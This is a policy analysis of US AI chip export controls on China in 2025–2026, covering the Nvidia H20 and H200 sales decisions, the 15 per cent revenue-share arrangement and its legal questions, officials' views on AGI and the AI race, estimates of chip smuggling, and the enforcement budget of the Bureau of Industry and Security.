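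Moolenaar proposed a "floating technical benchmark" slightly above current Chinese capability. This was almost the same rule as Lutnick's, but Moolenaar used it to argue against the sale. The two men differed over whether to count a Chinese chip that exists only in small numbers. Bessent had said that Huawei already had an equivalent chip, but Kessler had told Congress in June that Huawei could make only about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025. Rhodium cites outside projections of 700,000 or more, which include the silicon that Huawei had obtained from TSMC through front companies.

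Whether Lutnick's argument works depends on how many AI chips Huawei can make. Suppose Chinese companies want 1.5 million a year, and an H20 is equivalent to an Ascend. If Huawei can make 200,000, Nvidia can sell a million H20s without taking any orders from Huawei, and China's annual supply rises from 200,000 to 1.2 million. If Huawei can make 1.2 million, a million H20s would displace 700,000 Ascends and add only 300,000 chips to China's supply. Lutnick's argument requires something like the second case, but the administration's own estimate matched the first.

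The argument could still work if developers who buy from Nvidia during a shortage stay with the company after Huawei's output grows. But Washington would then be giving China computing power now in return for leverage later, and an official who expected AGI within a few years would be unlikely to accept that trade.

The administration's policy on chipmaking tools was at least consistent with Lutnick's reasoning for selling China chips but not the tools to make them. Rhodium expected that reasoning to keep the tool controls in place. On 29 August, while it was processing H20 licences, BIS withdrew a standing permission that had let Samsung and SK Hynix ship American tools to their factories in China without individual licences. But those factories belong to South Korean companies, and someone worried only about China's military might also have withdrawn the permission.

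### Fifteen per cent

Trump said he had haggled with Huang over the revenue share. Huang asked him to let Nvidia sell the H20, and Trump replied that Nvidia should pay the country something in return. According to OPB, Trump asked for 20 per cent and Huang got him down to 15. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308. According to Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Is Open to Discussing Use of Nvidia Chips With China* (2025), Bessent said that the idea was Trump's and that the money could pay down the national debt.

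The sums were small for the US government. Nvidia had expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in one quarter. If it won all of that back, the government's 15 per cent share would be $1.2 billion a quarter, or $4.8 billion a year, compared with a federal debt of roughly $37 trillion.

If the H20 is dangerous in Chinese hands, the payment does not make it safer. The money moves from an American company to the American government, so the country as a whole is no better off unless Nvidia passes the cost on to its customers. The H20 sold early on for about $12,000, and Nvidia would have to charge about $14,100 to keep that much after the government's share. Chinese companies might then buy fewer chips, but they would also have more reason to buy from Huawei, which Lutnick said he wanted to prevent.

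If the H20 is harmless, on the other hand, the government had no security reason to require a licence and was just taxing a sale. Officials could have defended the charge as a tax on a slightly harmful product, like a tax on pollution, but they did not, and such a tax would start from an estimate of the harm. Krishnamoorthi complained that the administration was putting a price on security, and Moolenaar also warned against the precedent. Bessent, however, called the arrangement a "beta test" and asked why the government should not extend it to other industries.

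The charge also seemed to conflict with the ban on licence fees in the 2018 export control act and with the Constitution's ban on taxing exports "from any State". Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that Thea Kendler, a senior BIS official under Biden, thought the legal authority for the charge was "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

The constitutional ban does not cover a genuine user fee, such as a charge for docking at a government port. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that courts consider whether the charge matches the exporter's use of government services, and are sceptical of charges based on the value of the goods. A share of revenue is based on that value. Jensen, a law professor at Case Western Reserve University, told Fortune (2025) that he could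 not see how anyone could call it a user fee.

CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* points out that many of the chips go to China from Taiwan, so they are arguably not exports from any American state. This may be the government's best constitutional defence, but it would not help under the statute, which bans fees for licences wherever the goods are.

It was unclear who could sue the government over the payments. Nvidia and AMD had agreed to pay, and if they sued and won they might lose their licences. Lawfare suggests that rival chipmakers, cloud companies or American AI developers might have standing, though it was discussing the larger share that Trump later demanded for the H200. By late August the administration had still not put the 15 per cent share into a regulation. Nvidia's finance chief said that BIS had approved some licences anyway, which The Wire China took to mean that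 the company could ship some chips without paying.

### China turns the chip down

Within weeks of the announcement, Chinese authorities were telling companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). Regulators also summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip posed security risks. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, had suggested adding location tracking to chips to combat smuggling. Nvidia denied that its products contained back doors or kill switches.

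*Great Power Antinomies* attributes the hostility to Lutnick's word "addicted", which recalled the opium that Western powers forced on China in the nineteenth century. The insult may have hastened the response, but Beijing had already begun to favour Chinese chips. Rhodium notes that energy efficiency rules issued in 2024 formally barred new H20 installations.

Ray Wang, an analyst at the Futurum Group, underestimated Beijing when he predicted that private companies would keep buying the chips because they needed them. In September China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken the terms of a 2020 merger approval, and the authorities effectively blacklisted another chip that Nvidia had made for China, according to the Congressional Research Service. By October Huang was saying that Nvidia's share of China's advanced AI chip market had fallen from 95 per cent in 2022 to virtually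 zero, as Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi* (2025) reports. "The president has licensed us to ship to China, but China has blocked us," he told reporters, according to The Edge Singapore.

The Congressional Research Service suggests that China could use its stated worries about the H20 to press for more advanced Nvidia chips. Whether or not that was Beijing's aim, it probably did not make concessions to gain access to the H20, since it discouraged purchases within weeks. Its refusal also meant that the United States could get little from China in return for allowing the sales, even though they were worth billions of dollars to Nvidia.

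### Bargaining or lobbying

Much of the evidence fits both accounts, because a company can also persuade a president who is willing to trade away export controls. Dominic Chiu, an analyst at Eurasia Group, said in an interview carried by Advisor Perspectives that Trump was "not ideologically fixated on the need to have controls everywhere" and would use them to win concessions on rare earths. That flexibility would also have made it easier for Huang to persuade him.

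The timing fits lobbying better than a trade bargain. China's leverage was greatest in early June, when American factories were short of magnets, yet the administration refused to include the H20. It reversed course in July, after the magnets deal had taken effect and just after Huang had spent an hour with Trump. Nvidia broke the news, and the known payment came from Nvidia. Two analysts told The Wire China that Trump's dismissal of the H20 as an old chip sounded distinctly like the company's private talking points.

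There were also fewer people left to object. In April Trump had fired David Feith, who ran technology policy at the National Security Council, and the administration later closed the whole office. BIS had lost at least 30 per cent of the staff who worked on export control policy and licences. Some officials told The Wire China that the deal with Nvidia resulted more from this loss of staff than from a new strategy.

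The trade truce, as well as lobbying, probably explains why Huang succeeded in July after failing in April, when his dinner at Mar-a-Lago seems to have gained him a few days at most. In April a concession to China would have undercut Trump's tariff war, but by July he wanted a summit and a concession suited him. Most likely, Huang supplied the request and the arguments, and the truce made the administration receptive to them. Lutnick may also have believed the argument about dependence, whoever first made it to him.

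The closing-window explanation allows for the US giving up chips under extreme pressure, such as a magnet shortage that shuts factories. It could plausibly have explained releasing the H20 in June, but the administration gave China access in July, when the worst of the pressure was over, to a chip that labs could use at once. An anonymous official pointed out to The Wire China that H20 sales now needed licences, which they had not needed under Biden. BIS could therefore have slowed or stopped the sales again at any time, although Beijing ended up stopping them.

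## What Trump officials said the AI race was about

On 23 July 2025, nine days after Nvidia said it expected to resume selling the H20 in China, the Trump White House published its AI strategy, *America's AI Action Plan*. The plan called for denying foreign adversaries advanced computing power and selling American AI to as much of the world as possible. In the months around its release, officials mostly described the AI race as a contest for customers. Two of the most influential, David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, publicly played down AGI.

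### Denial and export in one plan

Sacks, the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, signed the plan's introduction. They wrote that the United States had to win the AI race just as it had won the space race, a comparison the NSCAI had rejected in 2021. The goal they described was "the largest AI ecosystem" rather than the first AGI. They said whoever has it will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This race has no obvious end, because an ecosystem can grow or shrink for decades.

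The White House called advanced computing power essential for "both economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", and said denying it to adversaries was a matter of national security. It proposed using location features on chips to check that the chips had not reached countries of concern. It also wanted new controls on the components of chipmaking tools, and threatened tariffs against allies that supplied what American companies were barred from supplying.

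The passage on exports called for selling the whole American stack, from chips to applications, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It said that refusing would be "an unforced error" that drove those countries to America's rivals. That month Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days (Federal Register, 2025). Each export package would combine hardware with data systems, models, cybersecurity and applications for fields such as healthcare and farming, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). CNAS (2025) saw the emphasis on exports as a marked change from Biden's reliance on restricting chips.

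The programme was for "allies and partners", and the packages had to comply with export controls. Selling H20s to China therefore fell outside the programme, and seemed to contradict the passage on denial. About a week after the plan came out, Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that much of it reflected a bipartisan consensus, but that his main concern was the "dissonance" between its position on China and the H20 decision. Eleven months later, Feith (2026) made a similar complaint in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*, writing that the plan's policies on denial "haven't yet been realized". The conservative economist Oren Cass opened his testimony to a House committee in January 2026 by reciting the passage on denial as his own message, then said he had copied it from the administration.

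At a CSIS event in July, Kratsios said that the "highest-end semiconductors" had to stay out of China but that the United States was not necessarily cutting everything off, according to The Wire China. If "advanced" computing power means only the very best chips, selling the H20 does not break a promise. But a buyer with enough H20s still has a great deal of computing power. Since the plan came out after the H20 decision, its drafters either saw no conflict or had little say in the decision.

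Dean Ball, a lead writer of the plan who left the government that August, told The Wire China that the real aim of the controls was economic competition over ordinary consumer and business uses of AI. He called the idea that they were about China's armed forces "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". If he is right, the plan's reference to military capabilities is poor evidence for the technology-lead explanation, at least in its military form.

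Two other passages count against a belief in a closing window. In the first, the White House promised that AI would complement Americans' work and not replace it. That is hard to reconcile with AGI, but almost any government would tell its voters the same. The second passage, which is better evidence, recommended studying the dangers of American frontier models because foreign adversaries would probably have the same capabilities "in the near future". Someone who expected a decisive lead would be unlikely to assume that rivals would soon catch up.

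### Market share

Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, gave the clearest definition of winning. He said that most of the world should use American chips, models and applications, and that "the metric is market share", as Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* reports. He suggested measuring market share by counting the tokens each country's technology produces, though Axios thought this would be much harder than it sounded, especially for Chinese systems.

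There is also a problem of definition, because a Chinese model running on Nvidia chips belongs partly to each side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world produces 100 tokens before any new chip sales to China:

| Case | US models on US chips | Chinese models on US chips | Chinese models on Chinese chips | US share by chip | US share by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sales | 60 | 10 | 30 | 70% | 60% |
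| Sales add to China's supply | 60 | 60 | 30 | 80% | 40% |
| Sales replace Huawei's chips | 60 | 40 | 0 | 100% | 60% |

If the sales add to China's supply, Nvidia gains market share while American model developers lose it. Dario Amodei, whose company would be among those losing share, argued at the same event that selling even older chips was self-defeating because it would improve Chinese models. Krishnan replied that the sales would take revenue from Huawei and slow its progress, an argument closer to the last row.

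Chris McGuire accepted Krishnan's goal but not his way of pursuing it. At the Council on Foreign Relations' December 2025 briefing, *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*, he said the American stack meant American chips in American clouds running American models. By that definition, a Chinese cloud company that runs DeepSeek on Nvidia chips is a competitor, even though it buys its chips from an American company.

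Axios noticed another inconsistency. If lost revenue slows Huawei down, then taking 15 per cent of Nvidia's Chinese revenue should slow Nvidia down too.

The architects of Biden's controls defined the race differently from Trump officials. Tarun Chhabra (2025) told the Senate that its first dimension was the race to develop the most powerful AI systems, and that American military and economic leadership might depend on winning it. On the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Sullivan asked who would be first to develop AGI or something like it, and said he wanted it to be the United States. By Krishnan's metric, being first doesn't count unless the country also wins customers.

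### Sacks and Krishnan on AGI

In a post on 9 August 2025, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), Sacks argued that AI was not following the rapid take-off predicted by "Doomer narratives", in which the leading model would improve itself, leave the others far behind and quickly become a superintelligence. He wrote that the leading models performed similarly on benchmarks and were developing different strengths. The companies also kept overtaking one another, which he thought "shouldn't be possible" in a rapid take-off. He added that models still could not set their own objectives, and that predictions of catastrophic job losses were "as overhyped as AGI itself".

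Sacks acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", but he rejected both beliefs that the closing-window explanation requires. According to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), his main point was that one model was unlikely to dominate all the others.

He compared five American companies, all of which could buy the best chips, so his comparison is weak evidence about China. If computing power largely determines how good a model is, companies with similar access to it should produce similar models, while a Chinese lab with far fewer chips might fall behind. Close competition in 2025 also didn't rule out a later take-off, since scenarios such as *AI 2027* placed one only after AI had taken over much of AI research.

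Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". In *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress*, Mowshowitz (2025) replied that the only evidence Krishnan had offered was GPT-5, released by OpenAI on 7 August, and that GPT-5 fit the existing trend. He thought Krishnan might be right about the next six months or year, but that this did not justify policies that treated AGI as decades away. The rapid progress of 2026 has since supported Mowshowitz's view.

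GPT-5 came out too late to have caused the decisions on the diffusion framework and the H20. Sacks and Krishnan may have been sceptical of AGI all along, or they may have welcomed a new argument for a policy they already supported. Mowshowitz accused Sacks of repeating Nvidia's talking points almost word for word. Sacks also had a reason unrelated to chips for playing down AGI. Fear of AGI strengthens the case for giving the state more control, and he thought the most likely AI dystopia was companies and the state working together to censor people in the name of safety.

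### Trump and the rest of his team

Other senior officials talked about leadership, industry and trade. When Trump announced AI orders in January 2025, he called China "a competitor" and said he wanted AI built in the United States, according to GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Turkel, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes Vice President JD Vance telling a Paris summit the next month that America led in AI and that the administration "plans to keep it that way". In a 2025 White House press release, Rubio said winning the race was "non-negotiable" and that he wanted the world to keep running on American technology. Lutnick and Bessent had defended the H20 sales by citing magnets and Chinese dependence on American chips.

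Neither these remarks nor those of Kratsios connect a decision on chips with when AGI might arrive. This omission is weak evidence, as it was in Sullivan's 2022 speech, but it is slightly stronger here because by 2025 officials no longer risked sounding eccentric if they mentioned AGI.

Sullivan told The Wire China in March 2026 that Trump sees China "through an economic lens, not through a strategic lens", and that Trump doesn't consider competition over technology when he thinks about the relationship. Sullivan thinks Trump mainly wants to sell more to China and get on well with Xi. Sullivan was judging a rival who was dismantling his best-known policy.

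Rush Doshi, who also worked for Biden, supports it with examples from Trump's first term. He told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that Trump had offered to lift controls on Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese telecommunications company, to protect a trade deal and partly as a favour to Xi. If so, Trump was willing to bargain with export controls long before Huang asked him about the H20. Doshi added that Trump's staff had usually been tougher on China than Trump himself, which would make the loss of staff in 2025 more important.

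### Fewer experts

Some officials blamed the Nvidia deal on a loss of staff, which went well beyond BIS, according to The Wire China. Trump had fired David Feith after a meeting with Laura Loomer, a far-right activist. Feith's office had helped design the Biden controls, and the administration replaced it with a team focused on supply chains. In July the State Department closed an office that had helped coordinate chip and AI policy. A former official compared the result to trying to build "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists".

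Power over AI policy moved to a few people, particularly Lutnick and Sacks, according to a former State Department official. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, reportedly had limited access to Lutnick, his boss. Lutnick and Sacks did not seem to agree on how many chips China could make. Lutnick's department estimated that Chinese output was far below China's needs, but Sacks criticised Biden's rules for assuming that China couldn't make enough to export.

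The strongest evidence for this account is the backlog of tens of thousands of licence applications at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), including some for chips and tools that Chinese companies wanted to buy. An administration with a firm plan to win market share would have tried to clear the backlog.

But a lack of expertise should produce mistakes both for and against Nvidia, and the main decisions on its sales to China after April 2025 went in its favour. The lack of experts can explain why nobody stopped a decision, but not why anyone wanted it. The former officials also have an interest in arguing that the government needs people like them. A State Department spokesperson said the reorganisation had streamlined decisions without harming core capabilities.

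The cuts suggest that the administration did not expect the next few years to settle the AI race. If it had, it would probably have kept its chip specialists or replaced them quickly.

### The case for selling, and its timetable

The strongest version of the administration's case extends Krishnan's point about Huawei's revenue to the rest of the world. If Huawei had less money and fewer customers at home, it would have less to offer buyers in Malaysia or Saudi Arabia. Developers there would build on American technology instead, spreading American standards. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the diffusion framework at Biden's Pentagon, accepted part of this argument, telling The Wire China that restrictions can create "market vacuums" for Chinese companies to fill.

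Beijing's resistance to the H20 also gives the argument some support, since it makes sense if Beijing thought that purchases from Nvidia were holding Huawei back. Sullivan draws the opposite conclusion from Beijing's complaints about the controls, telling The Wire China that China wants them lifted "because they are effective". Both could be right, since American chips can help Chinese AI labs while hurting Chinese chipmakers.

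Experience in other industries is less encouraging for the administration. Feith pointed out that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without facing comparable American export controls. Horowitz told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing that attempts to drive out Chinese producers by selling into their market had failed in every other product category for decades. That is probably an overstatement, because China still buys most of its airliners from Boeing and Airbus, but subsidies have often kept Chinese firms in business until they could compete.

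Jessica Brandt, another speaker at the briefing, suggested that renting chips to Chinese companies would be a better way to keep them dependent. Washington could cut off their access at any time, and both Nvidia and American cloud companies would earn money.

Even if sales do slow Huawei, the benefit comes later than the cost. Suppose China's own chips give it 100 units of computing power, and that this grows by 60 per cent a year. American sales immediately raise the total to 200, but they take so many of Huawei's customers that China's total then grows by only 30 per cent a year. After t years China has 100 × 1.6^t units without the sales and 200 × 1.3^t with them:

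| Years from now | Without sales | With sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 256 | 338 |
| 4 | 655 | 571 |
| 6 | 1,678 | 965 |

The sales give China more computing power than it would otherwise have had for about 3.3 years, and less after that. If AI becomes decisive in two years, China will have about a third more computing power because of the sales. If it takes six years, China will have over 40 per cent less. The result depends heavily on how much the sales slow China's growth. If they only reduce it from 60 to 55 per cent, China will have more computing power for almost 22 years, and Beijing can extend that period by making its companies buy from Huawei.

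The case for selling assumes that AI will take a fairly long time to become decisive and that Huawei needs the customers it loses. McGuire told the briefing that the H200 sales would make sense if AI turned out not to matter much, but that this contradicted everything else the administration said about AI. Horowitz offered a better defence, that the competition might be a "generational marathon" in which no single chip is critical. Sacks's scepticism about a rapid take-off fits that view, as does the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), which describes AI as a technology that will shape growth and security "for decades to come".

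The Action Plan's proposed controls on chipmaking equipment would matter most in a contest that long. But Feith wrote in June 2026 that China was still buying enormous volumes of it and that negotiations with allies had not yet produced results.

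## Chip smuggling and what was spent to stop it

Chip controls can't preserve an American lead if the chips reach China anyway. If the closing-window explanation is right, the government should have spent heavily on agents and inspections, which cost very little compared with the sales it made Nvidia give up. Smugglers probably moved more than 100,000 controlled AI chips into China in 2024 and more in 2025. BIS had about $86 million in each of those fiscal years to enforce all its export controls, including those on guns and on electronics for Russia's army. Whether this small budget shows a lack of resolve depends on who kept it small.

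### How many chips reached China

In October 2023, a year after the first rule, smuggling still looked like a minor problem. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, or possibly a few thousand, would enter China that year, mostly through independent traders. That month BIS moved to ban the A800 and H800, which gave Chinese labs much more reason to look for smuggled chips.

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They drew on investigations by six news outlets and on their own search of three Chinese websites, where they found 57 listings for servers with controlled chips and 75 for single cards. Sellers who mentioned their stock had an average of about 1,200 chips per server listing and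 400 per card listing. If every seller had that much, the total would be

57 × 1,200 + 75 × 400 = 98,400 chips

Some of the listings were probably fake, and large buyers were unlikely to shop on a public website. Grunewald and Fist therefore used the search mainly as evidence that a market existed.

They made the estimate by multiplying factors such as the number of sellers and the number of chips each sold in a year, with a range for each because nobody knows the true figures. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, reused some of these ranges in *Diversion and resale* (2026). It assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, which gives 117,000 chips. Epoch AI also assumed that around 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which raises the total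 to about 143,000. Most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how many chips a typical seller handles. If each of the 75 sellers had handled 12,000, they would have sold 900,000.

Epoch AI also added up the known cases of chips allegedly diverted from legal supply chains. The total was nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, measured by its speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a newer chip such as Nvidia's B200 counts as more than one. Epoch AI then adjusted the total down, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, and up, to allow for undetected smuggling.

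The allowance for unnoticed smuggling matters most. Suppose that 150,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases really reached China:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 80% | 187,500 |
| 25% | 600,000 |
| 10% | 1,500,000 |

Epoch AI's central estimate was that about 25 per cent of chip smuggling was detected. It based this partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be poor guides to chip smuggling. Combining its two methods, it estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total computing power. It gave a 90 per cent chance that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

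ChinaTalk's analyst Aqib Zakaria produced another estimate, which Epoch AI sets beside the others. Counted in chips, with ranges in brackets, they are:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | about 140,000 (10,000 to several hundred thousand) | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |

The figures are close partly because they rely on some of the same evidence. Zakaria started from the 2024 estimate by Grunewald and Fist, and Epoch AI borrowed their ranges for sellers. The indictments that Epoch AI added are the main independent check, and they also point to large-scale smuggling.

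By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that all the H20s China imported before the April 2025 ban were equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. If its central estimate is right, smuggling gave Chinese developers about three times as much processing power as the H20, the chip Washington debated for much of 2025. This comparison leaves out the H20's fast memory, but the smuggled chips probably mattered more for training.

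These totals exclude the processors that Huawei obtained from TSMC and the chips that Chinese companies rented abroad, a practice BIS left mostly legal until November 2026. They include some purchases by the Chinese state. The research group C4ADS, working with The New York Times in 2024, reviewed more than 100,000 procurement documents and identified 12 state-affiliated organisations that had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Even an official worried only about China's armed forces therefore had good reason to care about smuggling.

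### How the chips travelled, and what Nvidia said

Most smuggled chips seem to have passed through companies in third countries, often in Southeast Asia, which bought them as ordinary customers and re-exported them. Grunewald and Fist pointed out that Singapore accounted for 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, far more than they thought the region's AI companies could use. This is weak evidence of smuggling, because a company can bill a customer in one country and ship the goods to another.

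Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to companies that build servers and often sell them through distributors, so Nvidia may not know who ends up with the chips. Grunewald and Fist argued that the law gives it little reason to find out. Prosecutors have to show that an exporter broke the rules wilfully. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew of a violation, but has reportedly been reluctant to do so.

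Nvidia has responded to reports of smuggling by saying that it insists customers and partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions", and that illicit trade "would be a burden on our business, not a benefit". The second claim has some merit, because widespread smuggling could lead BIS to extend its ban to the countries the chips pass through. But Nvidia is still paid for chips that smugglers later divert. Supermicro, a large American server maker whose products often appear in these reports, has said that it follows all US export requirements.

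These statements are weak evidence of how well the companies' checks work. The Information reported one case in which a broker arranged an order of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million. The order was large enough to require an inspection by Nvidia staff, but the chips still went to China.

### Prosecutions and investigations

Epoch AI's list of alleged diversions includes these cases:

| Case | Chips | Basis |
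|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | about 80,000, in servers worth $2.5 billion | US indictment; a company executive arrested |
| Megaspeed | about 50,000, worth about $1.7 billion | Press investigation |
| Aperia and Li Ming | about 15,600 H100s, worth $390 million | Three arrests in Singapore |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal in the United States |
| ALX Solutions | about 1,600 H100s | US criminal charges |
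| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | US criminal charges |

The first two cases account for about nine-tenths of the computing power on the list. As of April 2026, one rested on an indictment that had not been tested at trial, and the other on an inference from missing equipment.

According to the Supermicro indictment, employees sold servers to an intermediary that had no capacity to use so many, and brokers then moved most of them to China. Prosecutors put a value on only some of the shipments to China, $510 million worth in April and May 2025, so Epoch AI used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the total. BIS put a hold on shipments to the intermediary long before the charges became public, but too late to stop much of the trade.

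Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. That leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for, worth about $1.7 billion at the average price. Megaspeed's chief executive has come under scrutiny for close ties to China. However, Nvidia may not have counted chips that were in storage or moving between sites, and Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none of the missing chips reached China.

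The smaller American cases became public over a few months in 2025: ALX Solutions in August, Janford Realtor in November and Hao Global on 8 December. Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China on the same day as the Hao Global announcement, so the government was prosecuting people for shipping H100s while the president approved sales of a better chip. The two actions are legally consistent, because licensed sales are not smuggling, but it is hard to see both as part of an effort to keep computing power out of China.

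The largest fines were for products other than AI chips. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS had reached settlements of $252 million with Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment, $95 million with Cadence over chip design software and $36 million with Bosch over electronics and car software. He said total penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and blamed the earlier figure on lax enforcement under Biden. But the yearly total depends heavily on one or two big settlements, and 2024 was unusually low. In April 2023, BIS had fined the disk drive maker Seagate $300 million for breaking the Huawei rule.

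### What each administration asked for

The president sends Congress a budget request each year, usually in the spring, and Congress decides how much to grant. The American fiscal year starts on 1 October, so fiscal 2023 began six days before the first chip rule. The table shows what BIS requested, followed by what Congress granted, with dollar amounts in millions. The totals for 2026 and 2027 come from *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (Torres, 2026), and the enforcement figures come from Kessler.

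| Fiscal year | Whole bureau | Enforcement | Enforcement posts | Stationed abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | – → 141.0 | – → 72.3 | – → 192 | officers in 7 places |
| 2023 | 199.5 → 191.0 | 85.2 → 85.8 | 247 → 247 | – |
| 2024 | 222.4 → 191.0 | 96.5 → 86.0 | 249 → 247 | officers in 9 places |
| 2025 | 223.4 → 191.0 | 100.6 → about 86 | 254 → about 247 | 12 officers |
| 2026 | 303.0 → 235 | 192.0 → 122 | 473 → 299 | 25 officials |
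| 2027 | 450 → – | 301 → – | 669 → – | 65 requested |

The 2022 figures exclude $22 million of emergency money for the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Congress extended the previous year's funding for 2025, so the 2025 enforcement figures are estimates based on how BIS divided the money in 2024.

One reported order for 2,400 H100s, at $50,000 a chip, was worth $120 million. The government spent about $85 million in 2024 on enforcing all dual-use export controls. The diversion alleged in the Supermicro case was worth 29 times that budget.

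Grunewald and Fist calculated that smugglers could probably outspend BIS by more than fifteen to one. They counted only $55 million of enforcement money, which matches the part that BIS classes as defence-related. If the full $86 million is counted, the ratio is closer to ten to one. They also wrote that the enforcement budget had fallen in real terms. This is true after fiscal 2023, when the budget barely changed, but Congress had raised it by 19 per cent the year before.

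Spending more on enforcement would probably have been a cheap way to limit China's computing power. If doubling the enforcement budget in 2024 had stopped just a tenth of the estimated 140,000 smuggled chips, the extra $86 million would have kept out 14,000 chips at about $6,100 each. The 2025 ban on the H20 cost Nvidia roughly $12,000 in sales per chip, and an H20 calculates less than a sixth as fast as an H100. The comparison is rough, because the tenth is a guess and lost sales are not the same as lost profit. But enforcement would have had to be very ineffective to cost more than banning another legal chip.

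The agents were also overstretched. In its *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security reported that its field agents had an average of 23 cases each, while FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work had 6 to 10. The bureau's 12 officers abroad had to check foreign buyers all over the world. Grunewald and Fist wrote that one of these officers covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and cited a report that the bureau had only two Mandarin speakers in May 2024.

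### Why the money stayed short

Each explanation for the small budget predicts different figures. If presidents cared little about enforcement, their budget requests should be small. If Congress was to blame, the requests should be large and the amounts it approved small. If the agency was slow, it should have vacant posts and unspent money. If the government relied on companies to check their customers, the records should show fines for companies that failed to do so.

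The Biden administration's requests were small. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Fiscal Year 2023 President's Budget Request* (March 2022) called the enforcement programme "undersized by an order of magnitude". It asked for 24 posts on top of the 223 in the base budget, though a tenfold increase would have meant over 2,000. It also proposed cutting $841,000 from the budget for officers abroad to match past spending. Biden had already approved the chip controls by then, though the bureau's budget officials may not have known.

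In its *Fiscal Year 2024 President’s Budget Request* (2023), the first after the October 2022 rule, BIS asked for $31 million more in total. Over half of that was for inflation, and much of the rest was for a new office that screens foreign technology entering the United States. BIS asked for two more enforcement posts that year and seven in the *Fiscal Year 2025 President’s Budget Request* (2024). Four of the seven were for officers abroad. Two of those officers would work in Central and South America on guns and on goods diverted to Russia, China and Iran. BIS tied only one of the four overseas posts, in Taiwan, closely to chips.

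Biden's officials have a partial defence. When BIS wrote its budget request for 2024, nobody had evidence of large-scale smuggling, and CNAS still thought the problem was small in autumn 2023. Newspaper investigations revealed a large market in the summer of 2024, after the request for 2025. By the time the next request came out, Trump was president.

Officials could still have asked for emergency money. Less than three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Congress gave BIS $22 million. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), which reviews the bureau's funding from 2013 to 2024, describes nothing similar for the chip controls. GAO also reports that BIS concluded in a March 2024 workload assessment that it needed more enforcement and technical experts. BIS published the request for seven posts that same month. It may have wanted more than the White House would put in the president's budget, in which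 case the small request reflects White House priorities more than the bureau's own.

Congress's funding decisions don't explain the shortage of enforcement staff under Biden. For fiscal 2023, Congress granted slightly more enforcement money than he had requested. It then refused increases for two years, leaving enforcement about $15 million below his request by 2025. But even if Congress had approved every post Biden asked for, BIS would have had 254 enforcement posts in 2025, only seven more than it had.

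Congress was a much bigger obstacle under Trump. He asked for 226 more enforcement posts for fiscal 2026, but Congress added only 52 and granted about a third of the extra enforcement money he wanted. The House Appropriations Committee's bill of July 2025 would have provided the full $303 million requested, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Funding Bill Backs Big Budget Boost for BIS* (2025).

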